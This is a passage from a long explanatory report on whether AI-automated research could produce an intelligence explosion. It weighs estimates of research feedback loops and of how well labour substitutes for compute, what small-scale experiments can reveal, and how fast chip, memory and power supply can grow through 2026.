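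The test's baseline is the pace of progress in 2020–2024, which makes it easier to pass than if the baseline were the pace just before late 2025. If the pace had doubled in between, the probability of passing with the later baseline would be between 20% and 60%. With either baseline, the probability assumes that AI has already fully automated research and doesn't include the chance of that happening by any particular date.

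### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback loop as it works now, while people still do much of the research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI could keep it going without any growth in compute or human labour. To test this, they multiply three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%.

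The first is the return to research, which is close to *r*. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1. The third is how much capability rises with better algorithms. From Epoch's data, they estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the ECI, which gives an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale. The second, how much research effort rises with capability, is almost unknown. They therefore work out how high it would have to be:

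1 × (research effort gained per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

To pass the test, each additional point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point over the 16 points. That gives the loop a strength of about 0.6, below the required 1. Reaching 1 would have taken about a ninefold gain.

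Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own estimates and covers only part of research. But an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase in the gain per point. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the gain on those last four would have been about 19% per point, enough for a self-sustaining loop. The paper does not claim this happened, but it finds that AI's contribution per point has been rising.

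The result also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold a year across the whole development process, instead of threefold. That rate would raise the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the observed 9%. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort yields less progress and the threshold rises.

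In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR has since measured faster progress at Anthropic (see "What has been measured inside AI developers").

The calculation conflicts less with Davidson and Houlden's than it appears to. As long as people do the parts of research that AI can't, improving AI helps with only some of the work. In the simulation, AI does all the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles the workforce. A feedback loop that was too weak in 2026 could become strong enough once AI took over the remaining tasks.

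But AI may also improve some parts of its software much more than others. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in training, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost no compute. Training then takes about half as much compute as before, and improving that process further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect the largest early gains where AI can easily check its results, such as in code that makes chips run faster. If that code already reaches half the chip's maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed.

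New algorithms may also need more training compute to be useful, as in Davidson's mixture-of-experts example. In the most extreme version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, once algorithms have advanced beyond what the available compute can support, improving them further doesn't raise capability. But past methods may work best at large scale only because developers were scaling up rapidly and had good reason to look for such methods. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would have reason to look for methods that don't need more compute.

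Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* warns that data could also run short. Removing bad text from training data seems to help only once, though AI might help create new material. Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many of the practice environments where models learn by trial and error.

### Naam's weaker loop

Naam estimates that the loop must become 5–10 times stronger, which would mean it now has only a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs. His chart of the loop draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own rough calculation puts the loop at about six-tenths of that strength. If their other two factors stay the same, Naam's range implies that each ECI point adds only about 1.5–3% to research effort, so sixteen points would raise it by 30–60% rather than fourfold.

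Some evidence from OpenAI is consistent with a gain this small. Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that token use per researcher at the company rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This shows that AI activity is a poor measure of research output. The number of experiments may have risen so little because the AI wasn't very useful, or because there weren't enough chips to run more. AI could also help people choose better experiments, which would speed up progress without changing the count.

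Naam also thinks the optimistic models overestimate the gains from large numbers of agents. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. In the experiments Naam reviews, adding agents speeds up work on many problems, but the gains diminish quickly on harder ones. The clearest evidence from larger teams suggests that each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the last. Naam argues that returns this weak could not sustain the loop if each doubling of efficiency also required a fixed percentage more research.

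This criticism applies less to Davidson and Houlden's simulation, in which a thousandfold increase in parallel researchers makes progress only about eight times as fast. Historical estimates of *r* also already include the waste from many people working on the same problems. Naam's evidence would count against the simulation if AI agents duplicate each other's work much more than people do, which is plausible when they are copies of one model. But experiments that add copies of today's models don't measure the effect of making each copy more capable. Naam acknowledges that there is little data and expects to revise his estimate.

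He also expects that a self-sustaining loop would require conceptual breakthroughs, which large teams of agents may be bad at finding. Patel thinks AI research depends less on such breakthroughs, and that much of it is persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He also thinks AI has quickly overtaken people wherever it could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. He points out that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and have since solved a famous open problem in mathematics in 88 hours. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once for that run, but its success doesn't show how much each additional agent contributed.

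According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas used an economic model and reached a more sceptical conclusion. They found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. These trends make an explosion less likely, but the toy model shows that they don't rule one out.

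## Whether research labour can replace experiment compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a laboratory can replace compute with labour. If σ is near 0, extra researchers are nearly useless without extra compute. If it is above 1, a laboratory with enough researchers can keep speeding up its research on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumed a σ of exactly 1, so its results depend on that assumption.

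### How σ limits research output

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research with a standard formula from economics:

*F* = (γ × *K*^ρ + (1 − γ) × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*F* is the research output that experiment compute (*K*) and human or AI research labour (*L*) produce together. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how important compute is, and 1 − γ does the same for labour. ρ is shorthand for the exponent. When σ = 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ). Economists call this a "constant elasticity" formula because it assumes σ stays the same however much the inputs change.

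As an example, suppose labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45, in units where *F*, *K* and *L* all start at 1. Labour rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. At σ = 1, output rises to 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times its starting level. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so output rises to 1/(0.45 + 0.55/10), or about 2.0 times its starting level. The table extends the calculation to larger workforces.

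| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 5.1 | about 380 | none |
| 1 | 3.5 | 45 | none |
| 0.83 | 3.1 | 14 | about 54 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | about 2.2 |
| close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ceiling appears below σ = 1 because ρ is then negative, so *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. At σ = 0.5, output approaches 1/0.45, or about 2.2. By then the researchers have saved all the compute they can, and the remaining experiments limit progress. The ceiling rises in proportion to the laboratory's compute.

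On Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, a fast takeoff on fixed chips requires software to improve about six times as fast as before. If the pace of software progress is proportional to *F*, then with the weights above, reaching that pace takes about 26 times as much labour at σ = 1 and about 53 times as much at σ = 0.83. Below a σ of about 0.7, no amount of labour is enough.

Whitfill and Wu also work out when an explosion could sustain itself. If σ is above 1, compute doesn't affect the answer, which depends on the returns to research, *r*. If σ is 1, the returns have to be higher, because labour is only one of two inputs. If σ is below 1, each discovery would have to make later ones so much easier that progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed team of human researchers. They find that fairly implausible.

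### Evidence from four AI companies

One way to estimate σ is to look at how companies respond to price changes. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if the two inputs replace each other easily, companies should have greatly increased their compute per employee. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a cost-minimising company raises its compute per employee about sixfold when σ is 2.58, about 1.4-fold when it is 0.5, and not at all when it is 0.

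Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

In the first version, *K* is research compute measured in FLOP. This gives a σ of 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 in simulations that allow for errors in the data. On this estimate, labour and compute would be strong substitutes.

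The second version replaces *K* with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. Whitfill and Wu calculate this as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor *x* that reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If they can learn what they need from a run a thousandth of the full size, *x* is 1,000. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing unless the number of these experiments also increases.

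The results differ so much because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls by a factor of ten while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, an experiment that uses 1% of the compute of such a run costs ten times as much as before. Companies bought far more compute as its price fell, which looks like easy substitution when compute is measured in FLOP. If the measure is large experiments instead, companies kept paying for them even though their price was rising faster than wages, as they would if their researchers could not work without them.

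Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either version. They have somewhat better data for the first. But adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the first version described research correctly.

The data are weak in both versions. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu partly guessed which chips each company was using, and they treat all labour as equally skilled.

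Their weakest figure is research compute. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of large experiments in their data is therefore constant by assumption, so the second estimate reflects how headcount changed with prices and the size of training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed much.

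The ratio for 2024 is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Experiments would then have used nine times as much compute as training, instead of a third as much. An error in the ratio wouldn't distort the estimates if it were the same factor every year, but outsiders don't have the yearly figures to check this.

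Whitfill and Wu also reran the analysis with some data left out or measured differently, and describe the results as qualitatively similar. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 implies a ceiling on how far labour alone can speed up research, but at 0.89 the ceiling is several hundred times the starting pace, so it would hardly slow a takeoff. The second estimate stayed near or below 0 in nearly every check. At the upper end of its wider margin of error, σ would be about 0.7, roughly the lowest value at which labour alone could bring a fast takeoff on fixed chips.

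Both researchers later worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls these findings inconclusive and proposes experiments. A company could randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and compute, using AI agents as the extra labour to save money. At lower cost, it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Doubling labour would be a poor test, however. With the example's weights, it raises output 1.46-fold at σ = 1, 1.45-fold at σ = 0.83 and 1.38-fold at σ = 0.5, and no survey of managers could detect such small differences. A useful test would have to increase labour at least tenfold, which AI agents make affordable.

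### Why AI research may differ from a factory

Other estimates of σ come from industries unlike AI research. Epoch AI cited 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson calculates that, with equal weights on research labour and compute, this value would cap software progress at about six times its present pace. He was told that economists' estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the cap between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

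Some of Davidson's reasons for expecting a higher σ in AI research are only reasons to distrust these estimates. The data are messy, and the ratio of labour to capital in them typically varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. These are good reasons to give the manufacturing figure little weight, but σ for AI research could just as well be lower.

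Davidson also points out that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. The economist Charles Jones suggests that this is because businesses gradually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory that suddenly gets more workers has too few machines for them, but over the years it can reorganise. Davidson expects AI researchers to reorganise their own work in days or weeks. In the extreme case, which he credits to Greenblatt, they could work through a neural network's calculations in their heads instead of running the experiment. But AI researchers also run on chips, and working through the calculations this way would take far more compute than running the network. Reorganisation would help more if it showed researchers which low-compute tests they can trust, although they would need to run some high-compute tests to find out.

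Estimates from factories are also based on the number of workers, so they don't measure the effect of making the same workers smarter or faster. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. This is a guess from a small group, but it concerns the kind of labour that would grow in an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu's data don't distinguish between kinds of labour, so they are not evidence against it.

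Another reason is that compute matters to research only because it lets researchers run experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. Both inputs to research, labour and experiments, then grow, although the formula holds the second fixed. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the scale of the largest models count, and better software doesn't increase their number if the laboratory keeps using all its compute for its largest run. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. Progress in algorithms didn't slow over that period, as it should have if these experiments were the bottleneck.

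Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. After talking to AI researchers, he doubts that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and he is sceptical of any ceiling below about 30-fold. This adds little to his other reasons, because the ceiling is the point in dispute and his view of it rests on the same expectations about better-designed and smaller experiments.

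His last reason is that progress can take several routes, some of which need few large experiments. A laboratory might improve the tools around a finished model or use the model to produce better training data. If a lack of compute slows one route, researchers can move to another. This is convincing for the early part of a takeoff but less so for the later part, because each route has limits and researchers would first exhaust the ones that need little compute.

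Greenblatt objected to the formula because it treats labour and compute symmetrically. If a shortage of compute limits what labour can achieve, the formula implies that a shortage of labour also limits what compute can achieve. He estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while labour on leading models had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If σ were low, labour would by now be so scarce relative to compute that extra chips would be nearly worthless, yet companies keep buying them. Davidson accepted this as an argument against a low σ when the formula uses raw compute. He thought the argument was weaker when the formula uses the number of large experiments instead, because that number has changed much less.

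Greenblatt suggested that a one-sided limit might be closer to the truth. More compute would always speed up research, since a laboratory can run larger experiments with the same staff, but more labour would multiply the pace only up to some maximum, after which nobody could design the experiments any better. He found such a limit somewhat plausible but doubted that it was as low as tenfold. A company would probably progress much more slowly than OpenAI if its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median one. It would be a strange coincidence if better and faster researchers stopped helping at exactly the level of today's staff.

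A one-sided limit supports the slow view better than a low σ does, because it is consistent with the industry's growing spending on chips. But with a fixed stock of chips, the limit would have to be below about six to rule out a fast takeoff, and none of the evidence indicates that it is that low. Davidson's points about smarter labour and experiments that need less compute both support a higher limit, though the point about experiments depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small ones.

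Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He argues that values in this range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but in the table above the results already differ threefold when labour has grown 1,000-fold. He estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. This is compatible with the 60% chance he and Houlden give to three years of progress in one year, because that required only a 512-fold increase in the earlier example.

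### What small experiments can show

Researchers can learn a lot from small models if a method helps by about the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how often this is true. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues undid that period's improvements in a small modern model, one at a time and then together, to measure how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy.

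Most of the tested changes made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together made training only 7.9 times as efficient as it had been with an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7 times, so some improvements partly duplicate each other. The total at small scale stayed below 100 times even after including other studies' estimates for changes outside these tests.

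They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Today's leading models are thousands of times larger. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching an easy accuracy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. If the trend held up to the size of 2023 training runs, the advantage would be 352-fold.

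Better balancing model size against the amount of training data brought another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 3,360-fold improvement in total, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The earlier estimate was about 6.5 times larger.

A laboratory restricted to small experiments might therefore have found most of the minor improvements but underestimated the major ones. Some methods might even improve large models while making small ones worse. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover and to use.

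Researchers changed how they balanced model size and data because small experiments had misled them. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. Two years later, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that both should grow in equal proportion. Later studies found that the first team had used models that were too small, left some parameters out of its count, and used an unsuitable setting early in training. Larger experiments corrected this expensive mistake, but the last two causes were errors of method that more careful researchers might have avoided without extra compute.

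Gundlach and colleagues' method also gives some support to the fast view. They identified the transformer's advantage by training models that were tiny by current standards and extrapolating the trend to larger ones. A single small test would have missed most of the advantage, but small tests at several sizes showed that it grew with model size. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, AI researchers who became better at this kind of extrapolation would raise *x*. If *x* rose tenfold, they could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips.

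However, the extrapolation is very long, because the trend begins at 10¹⁶ FLOP and the 2023 runs used about a million times as much. Gundlach and colleagues say the exact gains could be sensitive to how they estimated the LSTM trend, though the two main changes still account for most of the explained gains when they vary the difference between the trends by 25%. They did not test mixture-of-experts models, better data or anything invented after 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Nobody had yet trained a large LSTM with modern methods to check the 352-fold figure, and doing so would take the kind of compute-heavy experiment that small tests are supposed to replace.

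These findings also weaken Davidson's argument that large experiments can't be the bottleneck because they became scarcer over the past ten years without slowing progress. If the transformer became more valuable every year simply because companies trained larger models, measured progress could have stayed steady even while researchers made fewer important discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to improve in efficiency by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout. Gains like those measured against the LSTM would stop if compute stopped growing.

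### AI labour and the missing experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines the related question of whether AI labour can replace human labour. The only compute in his model is inference compute. He divides research into many tasks and assumes that strong performance on some cannot easily make up for weak performance on others. His σ measures how well the tasks substitute for each other, so it is a different quantity from Whitfill and Wu's.

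In this model, two kinds of progress drive the feedback loop. AI can become capable of a larger share of research tasks, and it can become more efficient, so that the same chips do more work on the tasks it can already do. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which limits output. For example, if AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises output to at most about six times what the human researchers could produce alone, using Tadepalli's central σ of 0.61. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is about 370 times, because people can concentrate on the few remaining tasks. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips supports the same AI workforce, which has to cover more and more tasks.

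An explosion therefore requires the returns to research to exceed 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency, which corresponds closely to *r*, is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. His estimate for capability, which he derives from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too uncertain and mostly describe the past.

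The 49% figure also doesn't account for the dispute about experiments. Tadepalli writes that experiment compute "appears nowhere in the model", although he considers it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. In effect, the model's AI researchers never have to wait for a test. He also borrowed his σ from Epoch AI's economic model of automation, since no direct estimate exists. Uncertainty about this σ barely affects his result, but that isn't evidence of how well labour can replace experiments.

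Tadepalli's estimate of the return to research depends on whether experiment compute counts as an input. He divides the growth in efficiency by the growth in research inputs, and his central estimate counts only staff. If experiment compute also counts, inputs have grown at about 1.15 a year in logarithmic terms instead of 0.86, and the return falls from 1.07 to 0.80, which is too low for an explosion. He includes this faster rate only as the top of his range. Using it corrects for the past growth of experiment compute, but does not add the ceiling that a fixed supply would impose in the future if σ between labour and compute is below 1.

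## How fast the supply of chips, memory and power can grow

If research labour is a poor substitute for compute, AI can progress only about as fast as the industry supplies compute. Manufacturers can make another batch of AI chips in months, but expanding production capacity takes years. By late 2026, customers had reserved much of the output that chip and memory makers planned for 2027 and 2028.

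### From silicon wafer to data centre

A company such as Nvidia or Google designs an AI chip and sends the design to TSMC, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC makes the logic dies, the parts that do the calculations, on discs of silicon called wafers. This requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. TSMC joins the dies and the memory through advanced packaging, mostly with its own CoWoS technology. The finished chips go into a data centre with enough electricity to run them.

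Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a chip's logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before. Installation might take another three months, the figure Epoch AI assumes when estimating how many chips are running. A chip would then start work about seven months after TSMC made its dies, if the buyer already had a place in the queue.

Adding capacity takes much longer. The table below combines estimates Epoch AI made in 2025 with figures from *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, and from the Tom's Hardware article *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

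| Stage | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC, with machines from ASML | About 2 years to upgrade a factory, 2–5 years to build one |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Several years for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Up to 8 months for new equipment to arrive, plus installation |
| Data centre | Cloud and AI companies | 1–2 years, or 1–3 years for the largest |
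| Power and grid connection | Electricity companies, or a plant on site | 2–3 years for a very large power plant |

Individual projects differ widely from these estimates. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Meta's larger Hyperion site will take four to five years.

### The stage that limits output now

CNAS finds that power for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production became the most common in 2026. The limit within chip production has also changed. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could still get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but could gain little packaging or HBM by outbidding others because they already used almost all of it.

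Logic dies became scarcer in 2026. The newest chips, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7, come from TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025. Customers have booked the more advanced 2-nanometre lines through 2028, as well as the entire output of a planned factory in Arizona where construction has not yet begun.

Packaging capacity is expanding faster. Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates that TSMC's monthly capacity will rise from over 106,000 wafers in 2026 to 227,000 in 2027, while Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) gives an increase from over 130,000 to 200,000. In May, CNAS quoted a description of packaging as "tight but easing". By October, however, TSMC was reportedly considering packaging price increases of up to 20%.

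Memory looks like the tightest stage, because its makers expect the shortage to last longest. Samsung said in October that it had allocated all its 2027 supply of HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and that the shortage would worsen that year and continue into 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026). One of its new plants, costing $13 billion, won't open until 2030, Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) reports. These companies profit when customers expect a long shortage and sign contracts early, but their own delivery dates make the forecasts plausible.

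Manufacturers build high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones, but HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. AI already accounts for more than half of DRAM demand, so buying all the rest would give AI companies a one-time increase of less than 100%. *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* (Maruccia) reports a projection that memory makers will raise output by about 7.5% a year, while closing the gap between supply and demand would take about 12%. Chip designers could try to do more calculations with each gigabyte, but so far every generation of AI chips has had more memory than the last.

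Manufacturers could have built more capacity earlier, but TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had started a boom in AI spending. That lower investment limits how many chips anyone can buy in 2026 and 2027. CNAS explains that manufacturers had expanded after the COVID-19 shortages and been left with idle factories, because customers had placed duplicate orders. Repeated cycles of this kind had already shrunk the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones.

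### How fast compute and spending have grown

Researchers often measure the world's AI compute in H100s, the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to H100s by comparing the maximum number of 8-bit operations each can do per second. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of those were running.

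In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips begin. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

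The total stock of AI chips grew about as fast. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch's comparison of all the AI chips sold by mid-2025 with all those sold by mid-2026. Their peak computing power rose 2.6-fold, and their capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. The second measure is a theoretical estimate of how many requests the chips can serve at once when an agent is working with a long text, so it also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. In one test, a leading Nvidia system achieved only about half its theoretical capacity.

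If both trends continued, a developer could add AI researchers faster than it could add raw computing power for their experiments, so the elasticity of substitution would matter more. But Epoch expects growth in the capacity to run agents to slow. Moving from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 raised this capacity about eightfold per chip, and the next step, to Vera Rubin, should raise it about 2.2-fold.

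Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026) cites a Stanford University estimate that AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity would have risen less than 200-fold by the spring of 2026. Second Thoughts' figure of 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022 is therefore probably too high, although its point about spare manufacturing capacity doesn't depend on that figure.

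Computing capacity at the largest data centres has grown slightly faster than the total. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. It was equivalent to about 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025. In November 2026, the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that these companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The brokerage KB Securities estimates that large cloud companies plan to spend $1.3 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027, 60% more than in 2026 (reported in Kim 2026, *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage,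 KB Securities warns*).

Much of that increase may go toward higher memory prices. KB Securities expects memory's share of AI infrastructure spending to rise from 40% in 2026 to 57% in 2027. If total spending rises by 60%, spending on memory would more than double, while all other spending would rise by only about 15%. The brokerage was recommending memory makers' stocks at the time, so its estimates may be too high. Still, when prices rise, compute can grow more slowly than planned spending.

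### Shortages, rationing and rents

AI companies have had to ration what they sell. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours. Second Thoughts reports frequent outages and at least three cases where Anthropic accidentally made its coding assistant worse while trying to free up computing capacity. Google reportedly failed to secure enough manufacturing capacity to meet its 2026 target for AI chips, and TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more. Meta said it would keep some older data centres running longer because it couldn't get new servers fast enough.

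In February, Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, guessed that the gap between compute supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day, according to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* (2026). Even 1% a day would multiply the gap nearly 40-fold in a year, so his figure is better read as alarm than as an estimate. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in April that chip supply would not meet demand until 2027. By June, he expected it to fall short for "several years", according to Financial Express' *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for ‘years’, TSMC CEO warns*.

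Power remains a constraint for some companies. Microsoft still described energy as its main concern in late 2025, whereas OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their main constraint had shifted from power to chips. A company that expects to be short of power also orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. In September 2026, SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market note, warned that grid builders could not speed up construction enough to match the growth in computing.

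Power could easily become the main limit again. AI data centres used about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and the whole stock of chips becomes more efficient at that rate, electricity use grows almost 1.9-fold a year. AI data centres would then need about 55 gigawatts by late 2026 and over 100 a year later.

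Renting AI chips became more expensive in 2026, although rental prices normally fall as chips age. An H100 cost just under $2 an hour at the beginning of the year and almost $3 by early August, according to market data in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). The newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. On 1 October, the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly list price from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

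How much rents had risen by late October is less certain. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing increases since January of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) cites the same firm but gives 143%, 111% and 54%. Asianet Newsable also mentions 143%, but as the largest amount by which rents exceeded what steady depreciation would predict, so one article may have confused the two measures. Rents for most chips fell in the first quarter, by about 23% for the H100 and B200, before rising again. Rents clearly rose overall, but the exact percentages deserve little weight (see "Indicators that would tell the two worlds apart").

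### Epoch's argument about lead times

In 2025, before these shortages became severe, Epoch AI argued that compute growth was likely to slow because larger projects take longer. A company that needs under $30 million of compute can rent it almost immediately. At $3 billion it may need a new data centre, which takes one to two years, and at $300 billion it may need new chip factories, which take four to five. Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using the result.

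Lead times slow growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. Epoch expected them to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, then wait to see whether the resulting products made money before deciding whether to pay for another. Longer lead times make each of these waits longer.

OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If each further tenfold increase takes a year longer than the last, annual growth falls to 1.8-fold and then to 1.6-fold. Epoch also mentions delays of four or eight months per tenfold increase, which would slow growth less.

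| Extra time for each tenfold increase | Annual growth during the next tenfold increase | Annual growth during the one after |
|---|---|---|
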